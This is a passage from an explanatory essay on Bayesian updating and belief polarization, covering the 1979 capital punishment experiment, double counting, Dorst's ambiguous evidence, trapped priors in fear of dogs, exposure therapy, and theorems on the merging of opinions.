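Their closest test of the 1979 claim compares people who read one report on each side with people who read two inconclusive reports. Supporters and opponents who read the mixed pair both ended up about 0.3 points more confident that capital punishment deters crime, though the difference among supporters could be due to chance. If mixed evidence polarized people, opponents should have become less confident.

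These are averages, and Guess and Coppock acknowledge that some individuals may have moved away from the evidence. Coppock argues from experiments on dozens of issues that opposing groups usually move in the same direction by about the same small amount. The groups still disagree afterwards, but only because they disagreed to begin with.

### When marking a study down is correct

The difference in ratings has replicated well, but it is not necessarily a fault in people's reasoning. Lord and colleagues accepted that people may reasonably rate a study more highly when it fits what they already have reason to believe, and gave reports of herbal cures for cancer as an example of claims that warrant scepticism.

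Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of a claim and thinks any study is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A sound study gets the right answer 80 per cent of the time, and an unsound one 50 per cent. A study then contradicts the claim.

| The claim is | The study is | Probability beforehand | Chance of a contrary result | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Sound | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| True | Unsound | 45% | 50% | 22.5% |
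| False | Sound | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| False | Unsound | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

The last column adds up to 38 per cent. Cases in which the study is sound make up 13 of those 38 points, so the reader should now think it 34 per cent likely to be sound. Cases in which the claim is true make up 31.5 points, so belief in it should fall from 90 to 83 per cent. By the same calculation, the study lowers belief in the claim even though the reader now thinks less of the study.

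If a reader is 90 per cent confident in the claim, a supporting study would raise that confidence to 94 per cent, and the reader would think the study 60 per cent likely to be sound. After reading one supporting and one contrary study, in either order, the reader would be back at 90 per cent, and would give the supporting study a 58 per cent chance of being sound and the contrary study a 32 per cent chance. Someone who began at 10 per cent would reverse the two ratings. Two perfect reasoners with these starting beliefs would therefore disagree about the studies much as the students did in 1979, but each would end up as confident in the claim as they were at the start.

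### Counting the belief twice

According to Lord and colleagues, the students' real mistake was using evidence they had already judged in light of their belief to strengthen that same belief, which is double counting.

As before, the reader gives the supporting study a 60 per cent chance of being sound and the contrary study 34 per cent. The reader then forgets that the 90 per cent belief produced those grades, and treats them as facts learned about the studies. With these grades, the supporting study multiplies the odds of the claim by 2.1, while the contrary study divides them by only 1.5. The odds rise from 9:1 to 12.6:1, and belief rises from 90 to 93 per cent. In the correct calculation both factors are 1.86, so they cancel. An opponent who makes the same mistake goes from 10 per cent to 7, so the two end up further apart, although the evidence should not have changed either belief.

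A shift of three percentage points is about a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale, less than Guess and Coppock's experiment could reliably detect. So the failure to find polarization after one pair of studies doesn't show that people avoid double counting. The error also builds up, and after five such pairs the believer who began at 90 per cent would be at 98.

If the claim is false and the prior is strong enough, double counting can stop the correction altogether. In the example, 65 per cent of all studies get the right answer, so contrary studies are 1.86 times as common as supporting ones. A correct reasoner who begins 99 per cent sure of the false claim would need about 25 studies, on average, to fall to even odds. A double counter who is 99 per cent sure gives a supporting study 2.2 times the weight of a contrary one. This more than offsets the greater number of contrary studies,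 so the double counter tends to grow surer as studies come in. Below a tipping point of about 92 per cent, a double counter still tends to drift towards the truth.

In Rabin and Schrag's model, people make a cruder form of this error by unknowingly misreading some contrary signals as support. Suppose signals are right three times in four, and a person who is 90 per cent confident in a belief misreads 30 per cent of the contrary ones. After one signal on each side, the person stays at 90 per cent seven times in ten and rises to 99 per cent the other three times. Their average confidence is 93 per cent, the same as for the double counter.

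In their model, however, the slant depends only on which side the person favours, not on how strongly, so the tipping point is a rate of misreading instead of a level of confidence. That rate is 33 per cent when signals are right 75 per cent of the time, 23 per cent when they are right 65 per cent of the time, and 9 per cent when they are right 55 per cent of the time. Where the research is weak, as it often is on disputed social questions, a little misreading is enough to make more research harmful.

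### When the same evidence should push people apart

The beliefs of Brody's two simulated voters could diverge for a time without violating Bayes's rule. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when people with opposite beliefs should both become more certain after seeing the same evidence. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, likewise argue that people can polarize while evaluating the evidence without bias.

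If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they have the same likelihood ratio and must update in the same direction, however different their priors. They can therefore neither polarize nor meet in the middle. They can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about a third factor whose effect on the evidence doesn't come entirely through the hypothesis.

In an example from Jern and colleagues, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so the same board makes Alice more confident that Smith is the better player and Bob more confident that Jones is.

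The 1979 students might have been reasoning correctly, and one of two proposed explanations is that people think researchers tend to find what the experts of the day expect. On this account, nine studies in ten agree with expert opinion if it is right. If it is wrong, the researchers' bias offsets the truth and studies split evenly. Two conflicting studies are therefore evidence that expert opinion is wrong. Alice, for example, is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder and 80 per cent sure that the experts think it does not. Conflicting studies raise her belief in deterrence to 88 per cent. Bob holds the opposite views, and the same studies lower his belief in deterrence from 20 per cent to 12.

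This depends on both sides thinking that the experts are against them, which is doubtful given how Lord and colleagues chose their students. Their survey asked whether the relevant research supported the student's view, and they picked students who said it did. If Alice and Bob each think the experts are probably on their own side, the same arithmetic lowers Alice's confidence from 80 per cent to 69 and raises Bob's from 20 to 31, so the two converge.

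The other explanation concerns the strength of the effect, on a scale from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong), where 3 and 4 count as deterrence. Alice gives the four strengths probabilities of 10, 10, 20 and 60 per cent, and Bob gives them the same probabilities in reverse order. One study points to 1 and the other to 4. Since each study usually finds the true strength, these results make 2 and 3 improbable. This removes about half of Alice's doubt about deterrence but only a quarter of her belief in it, so her belief rises from 80 to 85 per cent, while Bob's falls from 20 to 15. This is consistent with the theorem, discussed by Danenberg, that two such people cannot polarize along a whole scale, because Alice also becomes more inclined to think the effect very weak, at 13 per cent instead of 10.

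Jern and colleagues claim only that the data cannot rule out either story. Neither story accounts for every answer. In both, a contrary study by itself should lower a supporter's belief, but the 1979 supporters reported a slight rise. The original paper gave no measure of variation, so that rise may be due to chance.

Jern and colleagues tested whether people polarize more when they should by giving 417 people a nonpolitical task online. A patient had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes. A chart of 1,000 earlier patients showed how common each disease was, and one class was more common than the other. Participants said which class they thought more likely and how sure they were. They then saw two test results that pointed to different classes, and answered again.

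- For some, one test named the commonest disease in the favoured class and the other test named the rarest disease of all. The second result is probably a mistake, so a Bayesian becomes surer. With one set of probabilities from the paper, confidence rises from 65 per cent to 82.
- For others, the tests named the less common disease in the favoured class and the more common one in the other class. Here a Bayesian becomes less sure, and the same figures give a fall from 65 per cent to 50.
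- A control group saw tests that named only the classes, which should cancel out.

In the control group, about 20 per cent of people became surer and a little under 40 per cent became less sure. Among those who should have become less sure, 52 per cent did, or 63 per cent if the researchers pointed out that the two tests could not both be right. Among those who should have become surer, 43 per cent did with that reminder. Without it, they were still more likely to become surer than the control group, but the most common response, from 40 per cent, was to become less sure. Overall, people's answers shifted in the right direction, though many individuals got it wrong. The result is evidence that people can polarize for good reasons, but it does not show that death penalty supporters do.

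### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

The students in 1979 wrote more about the flaws of the study they disagreed with, presumably because they had looked harder for them. Kelly defends people who do this unknowingly on the grounds that a surprising study deserves more of a reader's limited time, as Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization* (2023). If two people each examine the study that surprises them, each will know of flaws the other has missed. They will then have different evidence, and both may reasonably become surer of their original views.

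That defence fails for people who know they are being selective. Someone who looks for flaws in only one study should expect to find them only there. If they find none, that should count in the study's favour.

In the earlier example, the contrary study lowered the reader's confidence from 90 to 83 per cent. Suppose a careful search finds the flaw in half of all unsound studies and never finds one in a sound study. The search will succeed about one time in three, and the reader's confidence will return to 90. When it fails, the study is more likely to be sound than it seemed before, and the reader's confidence should drop to 79. The average is still 83. A reader who counts only the successful searches will stay at 83 after a failed one, so the average will be 85, and the reader will gain those two points again with each contrary study.

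### Polarization that people can see coming

Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, points out that people who polarize in the way Jern and colleagues explain could not have predicted that they would. Before seeing any studies, Alice gives a 40 per cent chance that the two studies will conflict, which would raise her belief in deterrence to 88 per cent. She gives a 30 per cent chance that both will support deterrence, which would raise it to 96, and a 30 per cent chance that both will oppose it, which would lower it to 54. Weighted by these chances, the average is 80 per cent, where she started. She therefore cannot predict that she will become surer, though an onlooker who knows that the studies will conflict can.

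Any standard Bayesian, including Brody's voter, expects their future probability for a claim to be, on average, the same as today's. People who expect better-informed reasoning to make them surer should be surer already. Yet real people can often predict which way their opinions will change. Dorst cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had no view on a technical question when he chose between graduate school at Harvard and Oxford in 1961. Most students at Oxford answered it one way and most at Harvard the other, so he could tell how his choice would shape his opinion.

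In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst gives a numerical version. Nathan has no political views yet. He is 50 per cent confident that abortion is wrong and 50 per cent confident that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between the two claims, so he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they are both true or both false. But he knows that most people who take up politics accept both or reject both. Suppose he thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that he will become 70 per cent sure that both are true, and the same chance that he will become 70 per cent sure that both are false. Then he expects his confidence that the claims are both true or both false to rise from 50 per cent to at least 56. Nathan could avoid this expected rise if he already suspected that the claims go together, but Dorst proves a more general version that doesn't assume he thinks them unconnected.

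Dorst's solution is to drop the assumption that a reasonable person always knows what it is reasonable to think. He calls evidence *ambiguous* when someone should be unsure how to respond to it. For example, a puzzle might ask whether any English word fits P?A?ET. Someone who thinks of "planet" knows the answer, but someone who finds nothing in a few seconds doesn't know whether there is no word or whether they are missing something obvious.

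Suppose half of all word puzzles have an answer, and people find half of the answers. A standard Bayesian who finds nothing lowers their confidence that there is an answer from 50 to 33 per cent, and their average confidence over all puzzles stays at 50. Dorst supposes that people are also sensitive to whether the letters look as if they make a word, though they can't be certain of that impression. Their reasonable confidence is then 67 per cent when they miss a real word and 33 per cent when there is no word, which raises the average to 58. People can therefore expect their confidence to rise on average, although in every case it is at least as accurate as the standard Bayesian's.

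To test this, Dorst tossed coins and showed some people a solvable puzzle when the coin landed heads, and others a solvable puzzle when it landed tails. On average, the first group ended up 58 per cent confident that the coin had landed heads, and the second group 36 per cent. Comparison groups drew marbles from urns, which gave them similarly lopsided evidence that was easy to interpret. Their average confidence diverged much less.

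Dorst argues that searching a study for flaws is the same kind of puzzle, since a flaw is clear once found but a failed search is ambiguous. People look harder at opposing studies because they are better at finding flaws there, so at each step they do what they expect will bring them closer to the truth. Over many steps they can become nearly certain of something they first doubted, and they can know in advance that this will happen. The argument holds only if they forget the details of each search and remember just the conclusion, like the readers in Fryer and colleagues' model.

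In Dorst's puzzle model, people who fail to find a word are on average 44 per cent sure that one exists, but only a third of those puzzles have an answer. Anyone who kept a record of their results would notice the gap. If they took 11 points off their confidence after every failed search, their average squared error would fall and the drift would disappear. Dorst replies that after any single search, lowering that belief looks like a mistake to the person who holds it. That may explain why people don't correct themselves, but it does less to justify the beliefs they end up with.

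The theory also predicts that asking people to be unbiased will do little, while getting them to examine both sides equally will help. Dorst cites several experiments in which this happened.

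## Fear of dogs and the idea of a trapped prior

The students in the 1979 experiment read the same studies and judged them differently. A strong expectation may also act earlier, by changing the experience itself. Someone terrified of dogs can spend an hour with a calm one and come away more frightened, because the hour felt dreadful. In 2021, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander called this a *trapped prior*, a belief that colours experience so strongly that experience stops correcting it.

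Alexander took the idea from Van den Bergh, Brosschot and colleagues, who described a "stagnated error reduction process" in *Better safe than sorry* (2020). The paper is about neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards negative emotions that raises the risk of anxiety and depression. They proposed that people high in this trait perceive threatening things in little detail and let their expectations fill in the rest.

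### How an expectation colours an experience

Both accounts rest on predictive processing, the theory that the brain combines signals from the senses with its own expectations, and that people are conscious only of the result. Alexander's simplest example is white wine dyed red, which many drinkers say tastes like red wine. *Errors or Adaptations?*, a critical review of such theories in psychiatry, describes an experiment in which some people who expected to hear "White Christmas" reported hearing it when only white noise was playing.

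How much each part counts depends on its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance. Van den Bergh and colleagues give the example of waiting in the street for a tall friend. In the dark, when the eyes supply little detail, almost any tall passer-by looks like the friend. In sunlight, few do. If the expectation and the sensation are both normally distributed, Bayes's rule gives a weighted average:

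felt experience = (expectation × its precision + sensation × its precision) / (sum of the two precisions)

Suppose a person rates encounters with dogs from 0 (pleasant) to 10 (terrifying). They expect a 9, with a weight of 9. They then meet a calm dog, and the raw experience is a 1, with a weight of 1. The encounter feels like the weighted average, (9 × 9 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 8.2, so the person sincerely reports that it was horrible even though the dog was calm.

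Alexander thinks fear makes this worse. He reads Van den Bergh and colleagues as saying that the brain takes in less of an experience when it is too unpleasant to bear. If the weight of the sensation fell from 1 to 0.5, the same calm dog would feel like an 8.6.

### Why the fear should still fade

An encounter that feels like 8.2 is still better than the 9 the person expected, so someone who learns correctly expects 8.2 next time and a lower number after that.

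Another learner might store the feeling as if it were new data about the dog. This person averages the 8.2 with the old expectation of 9, again weighting the expectation nine to one, and gets 8.9. The calm dog now counts for a hundredth of the total instead of a tenth, but the expectation has still fallen, and it will fall again at the next harmless encounter.

The long-run outcome depends on whether the weights change. They may stay at nine to one, as they would for someone whose old experiences fade. Or the expectation may gain weight with every encounter, as it would for someone who thinks dogs never change and adds each encounter to the total.

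| Harmless encounters | Correct learner, fixed weights | Stores the feeling, fixed weights | Correct learner, growing weight | Stores the feeling, growing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

With fixed weights, a person who stores the feeling still learns, but needs 69 harmless encounters to get below 5, compared with seven for the correct learner. With a growing weight, the sensation loses influence twice, once in forming the feeling and again in storing it, and the later changes become so small that the expectation never falls below 8.2. Alexander set out to explain how harmless encounters can make the fear worse, and even in this case none of them does.

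He had noticed the difficulty in an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten. There he imagined a depressed person who expects a date to rate −9, has one that is really a 0, and experiences it as −6. Enough such dates ought to cure the depression. People he asked doubted that it could be so simple, and he guessed that the mind may store only "bad" and "not bad". He also pointed out that most depressions eventually lift.

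His guess would produce a trapped prior. Suppose the person remembers any encounter with a dog that felt worse than 5 as a 10, and any other as a 1. The calm dog felt like 8.2, so it is remembered as a 10, and with fixed weights the expectation rises from 9 to 9.1. After ten calm dogs it is nearly 9.7. The fear grows if the person starts out expecting more than about 5.4, and below that it fades as fast as the correct learner's.

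Alexander doubts that a strict point of no return exists, and suspects that priors are trapped only relative to the amount of evidence people ordinarily meet. The two-entry version does have such a point, which depends on the weights and not on the number of calm dogs. If the person attended to the dog closely enough for the sensation to outweigh the expectation, the encounter would feel better than 5 and would be recorded as a good one.

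### Polar bears

Several readers objected that the fault lies in how the person learns, not in the prior. The feeling of 8.2 already includes the expectation of 9, so anyone who uses it to confirm that expectation is counting the expectation twice, as the students in 1979 may have done. A person with the same prior who updated correctly would lose the fear.

Alexander's favourite illustration, from Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), is a friend near Berkeley who reports seeing an animal. He believes her if she says it was a coyote, but if she says it was a polar bear, he assumes that she is mistaken, lying or hallucinating. This is sensible, though it looks like confirmation bias. In 2021 he argued that if a person's method of combining priors with experience were "just a little off", they could go on rejecting evidence of polar bears for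 ever, with no emotion involved.

The main reply is that a low prior never changes whether evidence counts for or against a claim. It only determines how many independent reports are needed to overcome it, as with the believer at 99 to 1. Alexander agrees that tracks, fur and photographs ought to convince him in the end.

Another reply is that the two reports are not equally good evidence. People joke about polar bears in California more than about coyotes, so some of the disbelief comes from doubt about the report rather than from the prior. A friend who never jokes is more believable, because she has presumably already asked herself whether it was really a bear.

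One possible small error is that people record their verdict and forget how sure they were of it. Suppose that 99 of the last 100 dogs someone met seemed dangerous. The next one wags its tail, and they correctly conclude that it is only 95 per cent likely to be dangerous. If they add 0.95 of a dangerous dog to their tally, the proportion falls from 99 per cent to 98.96. If they round up and add a whole one, it rises to 99.01, so an encounter that should have slightly weakened the belief strengthens it.

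Alternatively, the person may never consider the truth. Someone whose explanations include "there are no bears, but people make a lot of bad reports" can fit almost any report into it, and so has little reason to think of another. Brody's voters who had ruled out the right answer were similarly stuck. Neither error requires an unusually strong prior, though a strong one makes both easier. With a weaker prior, the tail-wagging dog would not have come out at 95 per cent.

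### Expectations and pain

Psychologists have tested how expectations colour perception most directly with pain. *Hacking the Predictive Mind* describes an experiment in which people first learned to link abstract shapes with pictures of high or low thermometers. They then saw the shapes before receiving heat on the skin, and rated how much pain they expected and how much they felt. The heat was equally intense whichever shape came before it. Expecting more pain made the heat hurt more, which in turn raised the pain people expected later.

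Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, left out the training. They showed 111 people ten random dots and told them these were the ratings that ten earlier participants had given the same stimulus. People who saw high ratings expected more pain and reported more, and the same happened when they watched others in pain or did a tiring mental task. The effect shrank modestly over three days but remained large.

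Yazdanpanah and colleagues conclude, as the arithmetic with fixed weights shows, that perception coloured by expectation slows the unlearning of a false cue but cannot prevent it, unless the feeling comes entirely from the expectation. They also found that people learned more from experiences that agreed with the cue than from ones that contradicted it.

Suppose one in ten encounters with dogs is a real 9 and the rest are 1, so the average is 1.8. A person who adjusts three times as far after an unexpectedly bad encounter as after an unexpectedly good one will end up expecting about 3. To stay at 5, they would have to adjust nine times as far after the bad ones. The colouring of the experience affects how quickly their expectation settles but not where. If every dog were harmless, even this person would lose the fear.

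Most people do learn from misleading cues. Hird, Charalambous and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception*, gave 61 people electric shocks after showing them numbers that they were told always predicted the pain truthfully. Half of the lowest and highest numbers were false. In the models that best fitted their ratings, people revised what each number meant as they went along. Individuals varied widely, and one participant hardly revised at all.

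These experiments support the idea that perception mixes expectation with sensation. They are weaker evidence about phobias, because they used numbers on a screen rather than a lifelong fear, and Hird and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of psychiatric illness. Van den Bergh and colleagues base their case about anxious people on laboratory studies of learned fear. In these studies, a harmless signal comes before something unpleasant until people fear the signal, which then appears alone. Anxiety-prone people tend to lose the fear more slowly, to fear signals that were always safe, and to spread the fear to similar things. These results fit the theory, but a difference in how fast people learn could also explain them. Van den Bergh and colleagues say that differences in method make strong conclusions difficult, and that their account still needs computer models and experiments that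 vary expectation and input separately.

### Avoidance

A person who is afraid of dogs usually crosses the road to avoid them. This can preserve the fear even if the person's perception is accurate, because they gather no evidence about dogs. The correct learner in the example needed seven calm encounters to get below 5, and someone who avoids dogs entirely will stay at 9. Getting home unhurt after crossing the road is no evidence that dogs are safe, since it would have happened whether or not they are. People who credit the detour for their safety may become surer that they need it.

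A person can avoid dogs without a strong prior that they bite. Suppose a bite would be 200 times as bad as the trouble of crossing the road. Crossing is then the better choice whenever the chance of a bite is above 0.5 per cent. A person who puts the chance at 2 per cent will cross every time, even though they are 98 per cent sure that the dog would not bite. If the true chance is one in 10,000, they will never find out. Van den Bergh and colleagues make the same point about the harm from missing a threat and from a false alarm, and conclude that such caution can be adaptive for someone with a dangerous past. If the person is making a mistake, it is ignoring the value of what they would learn from an encounter.

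### Exposure therapy

Exposure therapy reverses avoidance by having the patient face the feared thing repeatedly and safely, often in steps from photographs to a caged puppy to a large dog. Randomised trials have found that it reduces specific phobias more than no treatment does, and more than placebo treatments do, though by a smaller margin.

The treatment's success does not show that patients had a trapped prior, because a correct learner who had avoided dogs would also improve, and so would one who stores feelings as data, given enough sessions. The versions of the theory differ over where treatment should begin. If a person stores feelings with fixed weights, each encounter lowers the fear by a hundredth of the gap between expectation and reality, so the most frightening dog lowers it the most. If a person has only two entries in memory, that dog makes the fear worse, and treatment has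 to begin with something that already feels better than 5.

Suppose this second person expects 4 from a photograph, 6 from a caged puppy and 9 from a Rottweiler. A photograph feels like 3.7 and is recorded as fine, but the puppy would feel like 5.5 and be recorded as bad. If a quarter of any improvement with photographs carries over to puppies, about thirteen photographs will bring the puppy below the tipping point. Bringing the Rottweiler below it will take more steps of the same kind.

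Alexander favours this version, and his evidence is that flooding, in which the patient starts with the Rottweiler, "didn't really work" and left people more afraid. He cites no trials, and the claim is too strong. Flooding often reduced phobias in controlled trials in the 1970s, although it was hard on patients. Clinicians now also treat many specific phobias in one session of up to three hours, moving through the steps quickly with the patient's agreement. Long sessions may succeed because fear wears off while the dog is still there, so the rest of the encounter feels safe. That would reconcile the two-entry version with these results, but it would also make a trap much easier to escape than Alexander's essay implies.

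Van den Bergh and colleagues think the critical step in exposure is to stop bracing against the dog and take in its details, which gives the sensation more weight. In the usual account, patients learn that the feared event does not happen. If Van den Bergh and colleagues are right, a patient who watches the dog openly should improve more than one who spends the same time tense and looking away. They present no trial that tests this. They cite an analysis of many treatment studies in which neuroticism fell by about half a standard deviation, mostly within four to eight weeks, and the type of therapy made little difference. That result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which one step is critical, unless every therapy includes that step.

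### From dogs to politics

Alexander extends the idea to political belief, though this part is conjecture. He suggests that committed partisans perceive the other side's statements the way a phobic patient perceives a dog, so even a neutral remark feels like further proof of bad intentions. If an opposing politician praises "law and order", for instance, they assume the politician secretly means something worse. Alexander compares this to how innocent gestures from a hated partner can become infuriating in themselves.

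His main evidence is the 1979 capital punishment experiment. He treats the polarization reported there as the distinctive sign of a trapped prior, but later experiments that measured opinions directly did not reproduce it. He also notes that partisans who know more science are more likely to take their party's side in scientific disputes, but this may be because they are better at finding arguments for it.

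Alexander suggests one remedy by analogy with therapy. The psychologists Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach found that partisans became more moderate when they had to explain, step by step, how a policy they favoured would work. Alexander speculates that this may resemble asking a trauma patient to recall an event in detail, since both might give more weight to particulars and less to the prior. A simpler explanation is that people who try to describe how a policy would work discover that they don't understand it.

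## When more evidence settles the matter and when it does not

Someone who fears dogs but keeps meeting calm ones, and remembers each encounter correctly, will lose the fear, however strong it was. Mathematicians have proved much more general results. Roughly, if two people reason by Bayes's rule and keep seeing the same evidence, their opinions will end up nearly identical even if their priors were far apart. In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando traces these theorems to the statistician L. J. Savage's work of 1954. Subjective Bayesians, who accept any consistent prior, often cite them when critics complain that their view lets people believe what they like. But the theorems hold only under certain conditions, which some ordinary situations don't meet.

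### What the theorems prove

In Savage's version, there are a few hypotheses, and everyone knows how probable each possible observation is under each of them. If the observations are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, the hypotheses differ in what they predict, and everyone gives the true one a probability above zero, then everyone's probability for the true hypothesis will almost certainly approach 1 as observations accumulate.

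Suppose two people are 99 per cent and 1 per cent sure of a false claim, and both see the same twenty independent reports, each with a three in four chance of being right. Typically fifteen reports will count against the claim and five for it. Each report shifts the odds by a factor of 3, so the ten extra reports against the claim divide them by 3 ten times, or by 59,049. The first person's confidence falls to 0.17 per cent and the second's to almost nothing, which shrinks the gap between them from 98 percentage points to less than 0.2. The first person's odds are still 9,801 times the second's, as they were at the start, and the two nearly agree only because both sets of odds are now tiny.

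In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result that needs much less. The observations may depend on one another, and there may be infinitely many hypotheses. Call the two people Ann and Ben, and measure their disagreement by the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, including events that only an endless run of observations could settle. The theorem has two conditions:

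- Ann and Ben see the same evidence, which keeps accumulating and would eventually settle every question they have opinions about.
- Ann gives zero probability to nothing that Ben thinks possible.

Ben should then be certain that the gap between them will shrink to zero. Mathematicians call the second condition absolute continuity, and Zaffora Blando describes it as Ann being no more dogmatic than Ben. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the converse in 1994, so Ben can be certain of reaching agreement only if the condition holds.

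The theorem doesn't specify how long agreement will take. Brody's voter, who starts 99 per cent sure of the wrong candidate, satisfies the conditions and still needs nine years on average to reach even odds. Ben's certainty that agreement will come is also calculated from his own prior. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that a related theorem, on which Bayesians converge to the truth, shows only that they are certain they will. Gordon Belot thought this certainty immodest. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that modesty should mean letting new facts resolve disputes between rival scientific opinions, which is what the theorems describe. Some philosophers have proposed priors that allow for failure to converge on the truth, but Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, show that with these priors a person can become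 certain of a false hypothesis as evidence comes in.

### Ruling out the truth

The rule that the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell is to give no claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles it. In 1650 Cromwell had begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese. If a person gives it one chance in a million, thirteen independent reports, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would make it more probable than not. If the person gives it zero, even samples of the cheese brought back by astronauts would not change that. Brody's voters who had ruled out the right answer could only settle on a wrong one or keep switching between wrong ones.

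A prior probability of zero for one claim can also make beliefs about other claims permanent. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two people who have opposite opinions about a claim, and a fair coin not yet tossed. If the opinions are extreme, one person is certain the claim is true and the other is certain it is false. Both give a 50 per cent probability that the claim and the coin will "match", meaning true with heads or false with tails. If they then see the coin land heads, one becomes certain of a match and the other certain that there is none, and no later evidence can reconcile them.

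Cromwell's rule is harder to follow when the possibilities are infinite. Suppose Ann is sure that a coin's long-run frequency of heads is one half, and Carl is sure that it is one third. Both think every finite run of tosses is possible, so no finite number of tosses can prove either of them wrong. But each gives zero probability to the other's frequency, so they will disagree about it as much after a million tosses as before the first.

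Nielsen and Stewart proved a theorem about the cases in between. Suppose Ben gives a 70 per cent probability to Ann's view of the coin and 30 per cent to Carl's. By the theorem, Ben should think there is a 70 per cent chance that his opinions and Ann's will merge, a 30 per cent chance that they will end up as far apart as possible, and no chance of any other outcome. Ann is certain that they will merge, because she has ruled out the case in which they would not.

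Nielsen and Stewart argue that nobody could avoid all such zeros. For example, a dart thrown at a line has zero probability of hitting any particular point, yet it hits one. Nor has anyone given a good reason why everybody should rule out the same things. Zaffora Blando offers another condition, for people whose priors a computer could calculate. Their opinions will merge if they agree about which endless streams of data would count as random, which amounts to agreeing about the broad regularities they expect in nature. This condition is easier to picture than absolute continuity, but they must still agree on it before they see any data.

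Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, judges forecasts by how well they do. If two forecasters keep announcing probabilities for everything to come, then either their forecasts converge or at least one forecaster is discredited. A forecaster is discredited if somebody betting at the announced odds could grow rich without limit and without risking bankruptcy. If the coin lands heads a third of the time, a gambler who bets on that basis against Ann will typically multiply the stake about 360 times in the first 100 tosses, so everyone else can see her losses even though her opinion won't change.

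### Not knowing how reliable the evidence is

Savage assumed that people know how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz (2016) showed how much depends on this. Suppose a person thinks a news agency is 90 per cent likely to be right three times in four, and 10 per cent likely to be wrong three times in four because somebody is feeding it lies. The agency then issues thousands of reports, three-quarters of them against a claim the person believes. Either the claim is false and the agency is good, or the claim is true and the agency is bad. Both explain the pattern equally well, so

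final odds of the claim = prior odds × (0.1 / 0.9)

Someone who began 99 per cent sure of the claim ends at 92 per cent, and someone who began undecided ends at 10 per cent. Further reports change neither figure, just as more guesses from Gloria Stewart could not distinguish telepathy from deceit.

The three economists proved that if people think every degree of reliability is possible, none of them ever becomes fully sure of the truth, and people with different priors still disagree after infinitely many signals. Even a vanishingly small doubt about reliability can leave a large disagreement, depending on how much probability people give to extreme cases. The remedy, as with telepathy, is an independent second source.

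Doubt about a source also affects how a person should treat a single report. In Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, a person hears how accurate a source is supposed to be but has a private theory of where its reports might really come from. Noor and Yang prove that someone who keeps the other rules of Bayesian reasoning must apply Bayes's rule to a blend:

probability of a report = trust × stated probability + (1 − trust) × probability under the private theory

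A reader of the capital punishment studies could justifiably trust a study less for contradicting their belief, if they thought its source might be guessing. Suppose a source claims to be right 90 per cent of the time. A believer who is 99 per cent sure of something thinks this claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that the source is guessing if it is false. One contrary report lowers the believer's trust in the source to 18 per cent and the belief to 97.7 per cent. If the believer had fully trusted the source, the belief would have fallen to 91.7 per cent.

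This delays correction but does not prevent it. If the source really is 90 per cent accurate and the believer judges each report by the same blend, it takes about seven reports on average to bring the belief below even odds, compared with three for someone who trusts the source.

How rare a report is also matters to someone who doubts its source, even when the likelihood ratio is the same. Noor and Yang imagine a text message asking for money, sent from a sibling's number. The message is probably genuine if the sibling texts often, but it may be a scam if the sibling almost always phones. They cite an experiment by Saeed in which people changed their minds less, on average, when a signal was rarer but had the same likelihood ratio. This is good evidence that people do not simply accept what experimenters tell them about a source, though it does not show that their doubts are well founded.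 An analyst could justify any reaction by inventing a new private theory for each report, so Noor and Yang require the theory to stay the same across a source's reports.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when none of a Bayesian's hypotheses is true, belief concentrates, as evidence accumulates, on the one closest to the truth, meaning the one that gives the actual observations the highest average log-probability. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 50 to 60 per cent. A doctor considers only two possibilities, that the rate is 80 per cent, as the maker claims, or that the drug does nothing, and starts out 99 per cent sure of the maker's figure. After 60 of 100 patients recover, the doctor is 98 per cent sure that the drug does nothing.

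The doctor used honest evidence and correct arithmetic to overcome a strong prior, but is now confident of another falsehood. More patients will only increase that confidence. The doctor's two probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, so they cannot show that both hypotheses fit badly. A separate check would reveal the problem, because if the drug were useless, about 500 of 1,000 patients should recover, give or take 16, and the doctor will have seen about 600 recover. That difference is a good reason to look for another hypothesis, though it does not identify the right one.

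### Sources that discredit other sources

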